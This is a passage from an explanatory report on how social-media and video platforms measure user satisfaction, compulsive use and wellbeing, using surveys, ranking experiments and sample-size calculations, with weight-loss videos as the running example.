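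Another option is to ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with their usage records. In the earlier example, four of the nine before-and-after clips (44%) were unwanted, compared with 5% of the cooking lessons. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends outside surveys of regret and loss of self-control to check whether a platform serves its users' long-term preferences. Regret works better as a check than as a target, because a platform could eliminate it by driving everyone away. Measuring regret also misses people who don't regret use that harms them.

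People disagree about whether to call heavy use an addiction partly because they define the word differently. Nesi would reserve it for the few users with serious impairment. People who apply it more widely point to products designed to keep users watching, while critics reply that this treats an ordinary bad habit as an illness. Hours of use alone can't settle the question for any individual, because they don't measure impairment.

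Kleinberg and colleagues make a more testable distinction. Moreish content makes people watch more today than they want to. In formal models of addiction, past use also changes how much people want or benefit from the next dose. Temporarily limiting use could help tell the two apart. If use returned to its old level as soon as the limit ended, moreishness alone would be enough to explain the earlier use. If people continued to use the app less, past use had probably built a habit, though a lasting habit is not the same as a clinical addiction. The distinction matters for policy because breaks might be enough for moreish content, while someone with a strong habit may need a longer period away or treatment.

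Companies often answer concerns about compulsive use by listing their tools. Meta said in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021) that it had introduced nearly ten products since 2018 to support people's wellbeing and help them manage their experiences. A count of tools doesn't show how many people use them or whether loss of control became less common.

### Where each measure belongs

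Each measure is reasonably safe for some decisions if the platform matches it to the right level of objective.

| Measure | Safest use | Level | Avoid using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Predicting initial interest, together with what the viewer did next | Ranking formula, at a low weight | As a company goal |
| Watch time | Choosing between similar videos on low-risk subjects | Ranking formula and launch tests | To rank diet content, or as a company goal |
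| Interactions | Finding posts that close friends want to discuss | Ranking formula | For public posts about health, or as a company goal |
| Retention | Detecting that users value the app less | Holdouts of six months or more, and company goals with separate health checks | As evidence of better health |
| Total time | Interpreting changes in visits and session length | Launch tests and holdouts | As a target in either direction |
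| Compulsive use | Finding features and groups with serious problems | Holdouts | In the ranking formula |

A company can make retention a goal because it has to know whether people want its product, but a failed health check must be able to stop a launch that improves retention. In a launch test, longer sessions combined with fewer visits should prompt an investigation even if total time has risen.

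A platform can also change the weights by topic. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to promote political posts, and two other companies at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said they ranked civic and health content differently. A video app could set the weights on predicted watch time, comments and shares to zero for videos labelled as weight-loss content but keep them for ordinary cooking lessons. It would then need other signals, such as quality scores or viewers' own judgements, to decide which weight-loss videos to show.

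## Asking users about single items

The most direct way to learn what viewers think of a weight-loss video is to ask them about it in an item-level survey. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where five of the seven platforms represented were already using such surveys. The answers are better evidence of what people value than clicks or watch time, but few people respond, and some viewers are pleased with videos that harm them.

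### From a question to a ranking term

A company usually works in five steps:

1. Choose a question and a scale for the answers.
2. Pick views at random and show the question straight after the video.
3. Weight the answers to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't.
4. Train a model on the answers to predict what any viewer would say about any video.
5. Add the prediction to the value function.

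The main advantage of surveys about single items over likes and comments is random sampling. A small share of users produces most likes and comments, so a model trained on them mostly reflects the tastes of people who react. A random sample of views also includes people who watch but never react.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes this process for Facebook's short videos. Each day, randomly selected viewers rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. There are too few answers to train a large model from scratch, so the team trained a small one that uses the main system's predictions of likes, shares and so on. The small model raised precision from 48.3% to 63.2% and recall from 45.4% to 66.1%, compared with Meta's older rules for guessing people's interests. Meta modestly boosts videos with a high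 predicted match and demotes those with a low one. It also uses the predictions earlier, when deciding which candidates to fetch, so the survey influences which videos are considered as well as the order of those already selected for engagement.

In a live test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose 5.4%, low ratings fell 6.84% and total engagement rose 5.2%. The survey evidently helped match videos to users' interests. But the video that best matches the interests of someone preoccupied with her weight may be a before-and-after clip.

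### Wording and scales

Small changes in a question can change the answers. Cunningham and colleagues' participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes *you* angry and whether it would make *people* angry. A viewer might be too embarrassed to say that a weight-loss clip made her feel worse about her body, but agree that it would make other people feel worse about theirs. Asking about other people avoids the embarrassment, though her answer is then partly a guess.

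In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on a large platform's video feed in 18 countries. They also tested whether a person's answer helped predict if they would come back the next day.

| Question | Answers | Correlation with intent to return | Accuracy in predicting next-day return (78.0% without a survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | | 83.0% |
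| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 0.63 | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 0.58 | 78.2% |

The three questions overlap but aren't interchangeable. For videos about learning or do-it-yourself projects, intent to return was closer to "worth your time", while for celebrities and fashion it was closer to matching interests. Only intent to return improved the forecast significantly. In a 14-day live test, adding its predicted answer to the ranking raised sessions per user by 0.03% and led users to report about 1.4% less content.

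A company that wants retention should probably use this question, but it is a poor measure of health because, like retention, it also counts people whose illness makes them return.

Several workshop participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Users readily agree that a video was "worth your time", so a cooking lesson and a before-and-after clip might both average 4.3. The model then has little to learn from, because the answers vary so little.

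YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) used a method from economics in which participants divided 10 coins among eight posts according to how much they wanted similar content in their ideal feed. People have to choose, because a coin given to a diet clip can't go to a cooking lesson. But the coins measure only relative preference, since a viewer who dislikes all eight posts still has 10 coins to give away. The task is also too long to put under every video.

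### "Good for the world" and YouTube's star ratings

YouTube has used surveys in its recommendations for years. It asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", according to YouTube's 2021 account. A model predicts ratings for viewers who weren't surveyed. If most ratings are fours and fives, though, valued watchtime will be almost the same as total watch time. An earlier version used a stricter standard, promoting videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently, Arab News reported. YouTube now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its recommendation system's two goals.

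Facebook tried the "worth your time" question on political posts in 2020. During a 15-day test, adding the predicted answer to the ranking reduced views of misinformation by 12%, although the question isn't about accuracy. People apparently consider much false content a waste of time.

The company also asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that widely seen posts were more likely to get the answer "bad". Facebook trained a model to predict that answer and demoted the posts it identified. Users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly, which left more objectionable content in people's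 feeds but didn't reduce sessions, and Facebook approved that version. A spokesman said the company never made a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

For weight-loss content, asking users whether an item is "good for the world" has an advantage over asking whether it was "worth your time". A viewer who enjoys a fasting video can still say it would be bad for others, so the platform can learn about harm to people who never answer. The question is less useful where the public is misinformed, because viewers may believe that a dangerous diet is good for everyone.

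A company can also choose a question because of the answers it will produce. Cunningham and colleagues cite former Facebook employees who claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. They add that a company can look for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial demotion. Answers to a question chosen this way are not independent evidence that the demotion was right, so the company should publish the wordings it rejected and their results.

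### How much a weak prediction can improve a feed

One platform at the workshop reported that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation in those answers. Such weak predictions can still be useful because a ranking system chooses a few videos from many candidates, and a weak prediction helps more when the choice is more selective.

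To see how much, measure both predictions and answers in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. If the platform shows only the fraction *q* of videos with the highest predictions, the average answer rises by:

$$r \times \frac{\varphi(z_q)}{q}$$

Here *z<sub>q</sub>* is the cut-off for the top fraction and *φ(z<sub>q</sub>)* is the height of the normal curve at that point. For the top 1%, the cut-off is 2.33 and the height is 0.0267. Dividing the height by 0.01 gives an average prediction of 2.67 SD, and multiplying that by 0.2 gives a rise of 0.53 SD in the true answers.

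| Videos chosen by prediction | Average prediction | Rise in true answers, *r* = 0.2 | Rise in true answers, *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 SD | 0.16 SD | 0.32 SD |
| Top 10% | 1.75 SD | 0.35 SD | 0.70 SD |
| Top 1% | 2.67 SD | 0.53 SD | 1.07 SD |

Half a standard deviation is a large improvement for such a poor predictor. Under the same assumptions, only about 3% of the chosen videos would be in the worst tenth as ranked by users' true answers. But about 29% would still get a below-average answer, so the prediction is much better for improving a whole feed than for judging one video.

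The real gain will usually be smaller. The candidates have already passed through earlier stages and resemble one another, the value function has many other terms, and an average answer of 4.3 out of 5 leaves little room to rise. Several platforms found that the same model did better on some subjects than others, and gave cats and politics as the example. A team that wants to rank diet videos this way should collect extra answers about diet videos and check the correlation for those videos.

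### Kuaishou's satisfaction questionnaire

Survey answers are so scarce that they have little effect on a model also trained on billions of clicks. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. On about 0.5% of views, the app shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". Fewer than 2% of those views produce a tap, so Kuaishou gets at most one answer for every 10,000 views.

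The method keeps the two kinds of data apart and then combines them:

1. The main network learns from behaviour, as before.
2. A small separate network learns only from the questionnaire. It can read what the main network has learned about viewers and videos, but the small network's own training can't alter the main one, and clicks can't alter the small one.
3. An extra training term pushes the main network to rank videos that people found satisfying above videos that they didn't. The team adapted this from direct preference optimisation, a technique for training language models on pairs of answers that people have compared.

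The small network learns from pairs of videos. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is its score for a video that the viewer found satisfying and *s<sub>j</sub>* its score for one that she didn't, the training penalty is:

$$L = -\log \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.13 if the satisfying video scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the two scores are equal, and 2.13 if the satisfying video scores 2 points lower. Training reduces the penalty, so the scores gradually match the order of people's answers. Both networks learn continuously, so new answers can affect the ranking almost immediately.

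The team tested the system for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in two parts of the service.

| Measure | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The method slightly improved people's answers to the question it was trained on. A week is too short to show whether the gain lasts, and the team didn't measure health. The question also appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it collects no answers about videos that people skip at once. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by also asking about skipped videos.

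To check that the answers were valid, Li and colleagues showed that satisfied viewers also behaved more positively towards the video than they usually did. This rules out random tapping, but it is an odd test of a measure meant to correct for the flaws in behaviour, because a questionnaire that agreed perfectly with behaviour would add nothing. A follow-up, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), treats the same answers as approximately true reports of satisfaction and measures how far predictions based on behaviour differ from them. That comparison is more informative, provided the few people who answered resemble everyone else.

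### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* provides better evidence that people's answers differ from their behaviour. Smitha Milli and her co-authors recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then said of each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

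People liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly better overall (by 0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection (by 0.18 SD). The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and made readers angrier (0.27 SD). The ranking selected political tweets that people said they didn't want, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the site.

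The researchers then built a third timeline from the same tweets, about 20 per person. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, then selected the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and made readers happier.

One drawback was that the timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Ziv Epstein raises a similar concern about a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by people's stated values, which could do little more than echo their tastes, according to Stanford (2026). Milli's team partly fixed the timeline's problem by breaking ties according to whether a tweet was hostile to the other side, which greatly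 reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side.

The third timeline was an exploratory simulation that nobody used. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and half of the small pool of tweets had been selected for engagement. The simulation used people's actual answers. A real system would have to predict them, so a platform whose predictions correlate with those answers at 0.2 should expect much less improvement.

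### User controls

Users can also state their preferences through controls such as "see less like this". The Knight-Georgetown Institute regards these as the most robust evidence of what people value in the long term and would use predicted survey answers only where explicit preferences are missing. This ranking makes sense for people who use the controls, but on most of the workshop's platforms only a few per cent of users used any control apart from following accounts. One platform found that prompts or more visible buttons could raise participation as much as tenfold.

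Defaults matter even more. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, compared two versions of a setting that hides like counts. When people had to turn it on, 0.72% hid the counts. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden, so the 0.72% doesn't measure how many people would accept hidden counts. But the other 65% switched the counts back on, so most users will find and use a control if the default takes away something they want. A default limit on weight-loss videos would probably work similarly.

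A control can help people who never use it if the platform learns to predict its use. Facebook found in 2022 that users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. It still trained a model to predict dislikes from signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and added the prediction to the ranking. "Worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. The result is encouraging because adding the dislike signal improved answers to separate survey questions, which is harder than improving the signal itself.

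Language models may let users describe what they want from a feed in more detail. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants described what they wanted in an interview, and the researchers built a feed from their answers. Participants preferred this feed 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. Feeds that people specified through a structured manual form did no better than the baseline. In an interview, someone could ask for recipes without calorie counts, which no single button can express. But interviews take effort, and people who won't tap a button may be even less willing to do an interview.

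### Missing answers and organised reports

Surveys may collect very few answers from the people whose answers matter most to a health policy. Suppose an app has 100 million views a day and gets one answer per 10,000 views, which is the best rate Kuaishou gets. If 1% of views are of weight-loss videos and 2% of those viewers have an eating disorder, the 10,000 daily answers include 100 about weight-loss videos. Only two of those come from people with an eating disorder, so a model trained on these answers will predict what the other 98 people think.

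Weighting helps only with differences that the platform records. Bakhshi and colleagues adjusted for age, region, time on the platform and activity. If heavy users answer 4% of surveys and light users 1%, weighting makes each light user's answer count four times as much. But if people who feel worst about their bodies tend to dismiss the survey, weighting by age or activity can't make up for their missing answers. A platform could recruit volunteers with experience of eating disorders and survey them separately, so that the average doesn't hide their views.

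Users can also coordinate to misuse controls. A 2019 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found people on Twitter reporting and dismissing posts to benefit themselves or a cause. A hostile group could report every video by a larger woman, and a pro-anorexia community could do the same to recovery accounts. Platforms respond by capping how much reports count and by giving users trust scores based on their past behaviour. They can also use reports only to decide what human reviewers check first, as LinkedIn does. Random surveys are much harder to manipulate because an attacker can't choose which video the question will be about.

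### Satisfied viewers who are unwell

Even honest answers from a representative sample would measure satisfaction with a video, which can differ from its effect on health. Someone with anorexia may find an extreme diet video inspiring, well matched to her interests and worth her time. The answer may also depend on when the question appears. During a late-night session, it may reflect the impulse that keeps the viewer watching more than her judgement the next morning.

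The experiment that paid people to leave Facebook before the 2018 election gives some support to this worry. The break improved their wellbeing and lowered the value they put on Facebook afterwards (Allcott 2019). People who had never taken a break would therefore have rated the service more highly than those who had.

A weak link between satisfaction and health also limits how much the ranking can improve health. Suppose answers correlate at 0.1 with a video's effect on the viewer's health, and the prediction is related to health only through the answers. Choosing the top 1% of videos would then improve the average health effect by 0.2 × 0.1 × 2.67, or about 0.05 SD. For viewers with an eating disorder, the correlation could be negative, in which case the same ranking would make their feeds worse. Only surveys of people's health could detect this.

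To lower the risk from weight-loss videos, a platform can reasonably demote a video when it predicts a low answer from the user, since few people are harmed by missing something they would have disliked. But a high predicted answer shouldn't exempt a video from a rule against extreme dieting or a cap on repeated exposure.

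## Measuring users' experience and health

A platform needs user-level surveys to learn how its users are doing, because ratings of single videos can't show this. These surveys ask about a person's overall experience, attitudes or health. Some ask narrow questions, such as whether someone saw disturbing images last week, while others ask broad ones, such as how satisfied someone is with their life. Changes in ranking are more likely to visibly affect answers to the narrow questions, but the broad questions are closer to what most people mean by health.

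### Bad experiences in the past week

Meta uses its Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS) to ask Facebook and Instagram users about problems such as bullying, hate speech, nudity and misleading content. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Béjar, 2023), a collection from Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who consulted for Instagram from 2019 to 2021, includes an internal page about the survey. The survey produces three figures for each problem. Perceived reach is the share of people who say they encountered the problem in the past seven days. Reputational reach is the share who heard about it from friends or the news. Intensity is how bad the people who encountered it say the experience was.

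People can answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". Meta included the middle answer because people might otherwise report an older bad experience as recent.

Reach and intensity can change separately. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2020 comparison in which Instagram found that recent product changes had made bullying less severe, according to users, but no less common. Reach also counts people, not incidents, so a girl who saw one upsetting weight-loss clip counts the same as one who saw forty.

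TRIPS concentrates on content that breaks Meta's rules. Béjar's team wanted to record whatever users themselves considered a bad experience, so it created the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Slides by Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, describe the survey that the company based on BEEF in the summer of 2021. The survey covered 22 issues, and each respondent answered questions about five chosen at random. Respondents who reported any issues then answered follow-up questions about one of them, including how often it had happened, what emotions it had caused and how long those emotions had lasted.

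In the previous seven days, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of their five issues. The share who had experienced any of the 22 issues on the full list must have been higher. But the list included app crashes and seeing too many ads, so the figure isn't a rate of harm.

The question most relevant to a weight-loss feed was whether people had felt worse about themselves because of others' posts, which Instagram called negative social comparison. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys said this had happened in the past week. About 65% of all respondents who reported it didn't know the person who had posted.

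These percentages are easy to misquote. In October 2021 Béjar told Mark Zuckerberg by email that 39.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had experienced negative comparison. He later warned that this figure was unadjusted and covered only teenagers who had reported some bad experience. In the slides, 54.1% of that age group had reported one, so about 21% of all 13- to 15-year-olds had experienced negative comparison, in line with the separate figures for girls and boys.

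The email's main argument doesn't depend on that number. Béjar wrote that only 1% of people with a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram took the content down in only 2% of those cases. He suggested that the company's rules might cover only a single-digit percentage of what was harming people. Nobody at Meta had measured that percentage, and many of the 22 issues need a fix other than removing content. Still, a platform that tracks only rule-breaking content would miss most negative comparison, because a flattering "after" photograph doesn't break any rules.

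Instagram also ran an experiment with the survey, comparing ordinary users' answers with those of a holdout group that hadn't received the wellbeing team's recent changes. Ordinary users were less likely to report disturbing violent images and trouble posting, but more likely to report concerns about data privacy. The slides list no other significant differences. Comparing the two groups is a much better use of the survey than tracking answers over time, because a news story about Instagram can change everybody's answers.

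People outside the companies can run such surveys too. For its index, the Neely Center at the University of Southern California asks US adults four questions about each platform they use. They are asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful or important, experienced something that affected them negatively, or saw content they considered bad for the world. *What on social media is bad for the world?* reports that the share of adults who had seen such content fell between March and October 2023 and then rose again. The index lets the public compare platforms, which no company's internal survey does. But people choose their platforms, so differences between platforms may reflect who uses them, and the index can't establish whether ranking caused a trend. Like all self-reports, it also misses harm that people don't recognise.

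### Wellbeing and symptom scales

Broader questionnaires measure how a person is doing without asking about the platform, so the answers don't depend on whether she blames it.

| Measure | What it asks | Time frame | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | How often five positive statements were true, such as feeling calm and relaxed | Past two weeks | Measuring wellbeing briefly, and screening for depression |
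| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Agreement with five statements about one's life as a whole | None | Comparing people's overall judgements of their lives |
| PHQ-9 | How often nine symptoms of depression were a problem | Past two weeks | Screening for depression and following treatment |
| Repeated mood questions | How the person feels now | The present, several times a day | Following short-term changes within a person |

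None of these was designed to detect the tiny shifts that a ranking change might cause. The standard WHO-5 score runs from 0 to 100, and clinicians often treat a change of 10 points as meaningful for a patient. If the SD is 20 points, an effect of 0.05 SD is one point. Moving one answer by one step changes the score by 4 points, so an average gain of one point could mean that one person in four moved one answer up one step. An experiment with thousands of people can detect such a change because random errors cancel out, but it would be undetectable in any one person.

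The Satisfaction with Life Scale is probably the least suitable measure for a short experiment. People judge their lives partly by their families, jobs and health, which a feed is unlikely to change in a month.

The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) measures symptoms of depression, which are closer to an injury than what the other scales measure, so it is useful for testing a definition of harm. Scores run from 0 to 27, and 10 is a common threshold for probable depression. Most healthy people score near zero, so the scale has little room to show improvement in them. A platform should therefore report how many people cross the threshold as well as the average score. The last item asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, and a company that includes it must be ready to offer help to people who report them.

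Repeated mood questions can detect effects that fade before a later survey, as the changes in anger and sadness did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X. However, answering them takes effort. Study volunteers can tolerate six interruptions a day for a week, but most users of a video app would soon stop answering.

None of the four measures is enough for a trial of weight-loss content. A general mood scale may miss the early stages of an eating disorder, when someone can feel energetic and proud of their progress. The trial would also need questions about body satisfaction and eating, preferably from a questionnaire that clinicians have tested on patients.

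### Inferring wellbeing from text and phone data

A platform could avoid survey fatigue by training a model to estimate wellbeing from what people write, what they watch or how they use their phones. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) describes research that has used browsing histories to detect eating disorders, and social media data to detect depression and suicidal thoughts. Such a model gives the platform a daily estimate for every user, including those who never answer a survey.

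A ranking change can make a previously accurate model of wellbeing inaccurate. Suppose a platform demotes sad posts and estimates wellbeing from the words people write. Users who see fewer sad posts may write fewer sad words because they are replying to different material, and the model's estimate of wellbeing would then rise even if nobody felt better. Facebook's 2012 experiment on emotional posts has this weakness. The team needs new survey answers from users with and without the change to check the model.

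Much of what matters to users' wellbeing also happens outside the app. Docherty and Biega examined eight criteria from a questionnaire on internet addiction and found only two that would leave a trace in a platform's activity records: a need for ever more time online and repeated failures to cut back. Lying to one's family about internet use, or risking a job because of it, would leave no reliable trace.

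To fill these gaps, a company would have to collect more intimate data, such as sleep, location or private messages. Docherty and Biega don't endorse this, because it would reduce users' privacy and autonomy and give platforms more power over them. A survey also collects sensitive information, but people can decline to answer it, whereas a platform can infer a wellbeing score without their consent. Advertisers might also find a list of unhappy users valuable. If a platform uses models to infer wellbeing, it should restrict them to volunteers, keep only group averages and prohibit their use in advertising. These limits remove most of the models' convenience, which is a good reason to ask people directly instead.

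### How far ranking changes move each measure

Ranking changes rarely shift broad measures such as wellbeing by even 0.05 SD, and users' answers to questions about the company are not much more responsive. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 Facebook document that found even large product changes rarely had a significant effect on whether users thought the company cared about them. The document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

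Specific experiences are easier to change than general wellbeing. One platform at the workshop said that "a narrow scope works": a company can reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but will struggle to raise their general wellbeing. Another suggested asking users about their last session, as a compromise between asking about one video and asking about their lives. YouTube has done this by asking people whether their homepage had too many clickbait videos that day.

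An internal Instagram study shows the same contrast. Hiding like counts on posts reduced reported negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general measures of wellbeing. The two results are compatible. If 21% of people would otherwise report negative comparison, and 2% of those no longer do, about four people in 1,000 benefit. Even if each of the four gained 0.5 SD in wellbeing, a large improvement, the average across all 1,000 would rise by only 0.002 SD. If the 2% meant percentage points, 20 people in 1,000 would benefit and the average would rise by 0.01 SD, still too little for an ordinary survey to detect.

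Re-ranking is unlikely to improve users' average emotional state by much, given that leaving Facebook or Instagram altogether improved it by well under 0.1 SD. Re-ranking could in principle do better than leaving, because it can remove harmful content and keep messages from friends. But most users of a general video app already see little harmful content, so they have little to gain.

### How many people a survey needs

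How small an effect an experiment can detect depends mainly on the number of respondents. With *n* people in each of two groups and results measured in standard deviations, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect *d* with the usual 5% test, that effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving for *n* gives:

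$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. An effect of 0.05 SD requires 6,300 per group, as mentioned earlier (15.7 / 0.0025), and an effect of 0.02 SD requires about 39,000 (15.7 / 0.0004).

Asking the same people before and after the change reduces the number of people needed, because the analysis can remove differences that existed beforehand. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of *ρ*, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*<sup>2</sup>, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it.

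| Effect | People per group, one survey | People per group, with an earlier survey (*ρ* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 63 | 32 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 80,000 |

These sample sizes count completed answers, so if one person in five responds, a company has to invite five times as many. Detecting the effect of hiding likes, which was 0.002 standard deviations, would take almost 4 million respondents per group with a single survey.

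Narrow questions also need large samples to detect small differences. Instagram sized its survey to detect a difference of one percentage point. For an experience that affects about 21% of people, that takes roughly 26,000 answers per group. If each person answers 5 of 22 questions, the company needs about 113,000 respondents per group. Narrow questions still work better than broad ones because a targeted change can have a large effect on the answers. Detecting a drop from 10% of users to 5% takes only about 430 answers per group.

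The table also shows that a study of only vulnerable people can be much smaller. Suppose a feed of diet videos lowers wellbeing by 0.5 SD for the 2% of users with an eating disorder and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.01 SD, which takes 157,000 people per group to detect. An experiment with only people who have the disorder would need 63 per group. A platform could recruit volunteers through clinics and charities, without trying to identify them from their data. The experiment would have to reduce their exposure to such videos, not increase it, and clinicians would have to supervise the trial.

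### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* is the most thorough public test of whether a different ranking affects wellbeing, although its main subject was political polarisation. Jonathan Stray and his co-authors invited researchers to propose new rankings, chose three with the help of judges, and added two of their own. The experiment included 9,386 American adults and ran for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election.

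A browser extension intercepted the first few dozen posts each time someone opened a feed and sent them to the team's server. Depending on the person's group, the server reordered the posts, replaced some or added others, and returned the new feed. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged and with the same half-second delay, so slower loading couldn't explain any difference between groups. Everyone saw unaltered feeds for at least the first two weeks.

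The effects below are in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level, and the ranges in the last column come from the standard errors in the supplement.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experience | Wellbeing (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 (−0.061 to 0.049) |
| Promote constructive posts, demote toxic ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.003 (−0.050 to 0.056) |
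| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.013 (−0.042 to 0.068) |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 (−0.068 to 0.042) |
| Add credible news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 (−0.071 to 0.039) |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 (−0.040 to 0.034) |

The fall in polarisation was small but meaningful. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In the United States that gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. People also spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X, but each change was less than half a minute a day.

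The four Neely questions measured users' reported experience, which got worse. This shows that a feed can be better for society by one measure but less pleasant to read, so a company that tracked only the benefit to society or only users' experience would have misjudged the change.

The team measured wellbeing with the five WHO-5 statements. The combined estimate of the effect was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.037 SD. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 20, the average effect was probably between a loss of 0.8 points and a gain of 0.7. The estimate is based on 12,727 survey answers from a smaller number of participants, many of whom answered more than once.

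Only 53% of the final sample completed at least one of the two later surveys, and only 3,739 people answered the last one. Dropout rates were nearly identical in the treatment and control groups, which makes a biased comparison less likely. But if people with poor mental health stopped answering in both groups, the result is weak evidence about them.

Users in the experiment also saw one question a week in their feed. One version asked whether reading the platform that day had made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. It got only 2,297 answers, and the margin of error was about half a point either way on a five-point scale. That is too imprecise to confirm or contradict the changes in anger and sadness that Piccardi and colleagues found.

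Such research is expensive for outsiders. The team contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, mostly to find participants rather than to pay them for surveys. Standing panels could make this cheaper. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, describe POPROX, a personalised news service whose subscribers have already agreed to take part in studies. They built it partly because researchers test most news recommenders on stored data and seldom on people. A similar panel for short videos would be valuable, though news readers who volunteer for research may differ from teenagers who watch short videos late at night.

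### "No effect found" and "no effect"

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that a change did nothing, or that the experiment couldn't detect its effect. The margin of error helps distinguish the two. Before the experiment, the team should decide on the smallest effect it would care about. If the whole 95% range is closer to zero than that, the team can reasonably conclude that any average effect was too small to matter. If the range extends further, the team can't rule out an effect that matters.

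If the threshold is 0.05 SD, the combined result of *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* passes, because its range is −0.040 to 0.034. None of the five rankings passes on its own, since each range reaches 0.05 SD or more in at least one direction. With a threshold of 0.02 SD, even the combined result is inconclusive.

Even a precise estimate applies only to the change that people experienced. Participants in this experiment averaged about 8.5 active minutes a day on the three sites on their computers, while just over half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. The extension couldn't alter feeds on their phones, so it probably changed less than a tenth of what a typical heavy user saw. If effects grew in proportion to the amount of feed altered, an effect of 0.04 SD from 8.5 minutes would correspond to about 0.4 SD from 90 minutes. This calculation is crude, and such a large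 effect seems unlikely, but the experiment can't rule it out.

The rankings also changed political and civil content, not videos about weight. The participants were adults, and the team didn't recruit people with eating disorders. Creators had no reason to change what they made, because fewer than 10,000 people had the extension. The result is therefore good evidence that modest changes to political content on a computer have little effect on average wellbeing, but almost no evidence about how a feed full of diet videos affects a 15-year-old girl on her phone.

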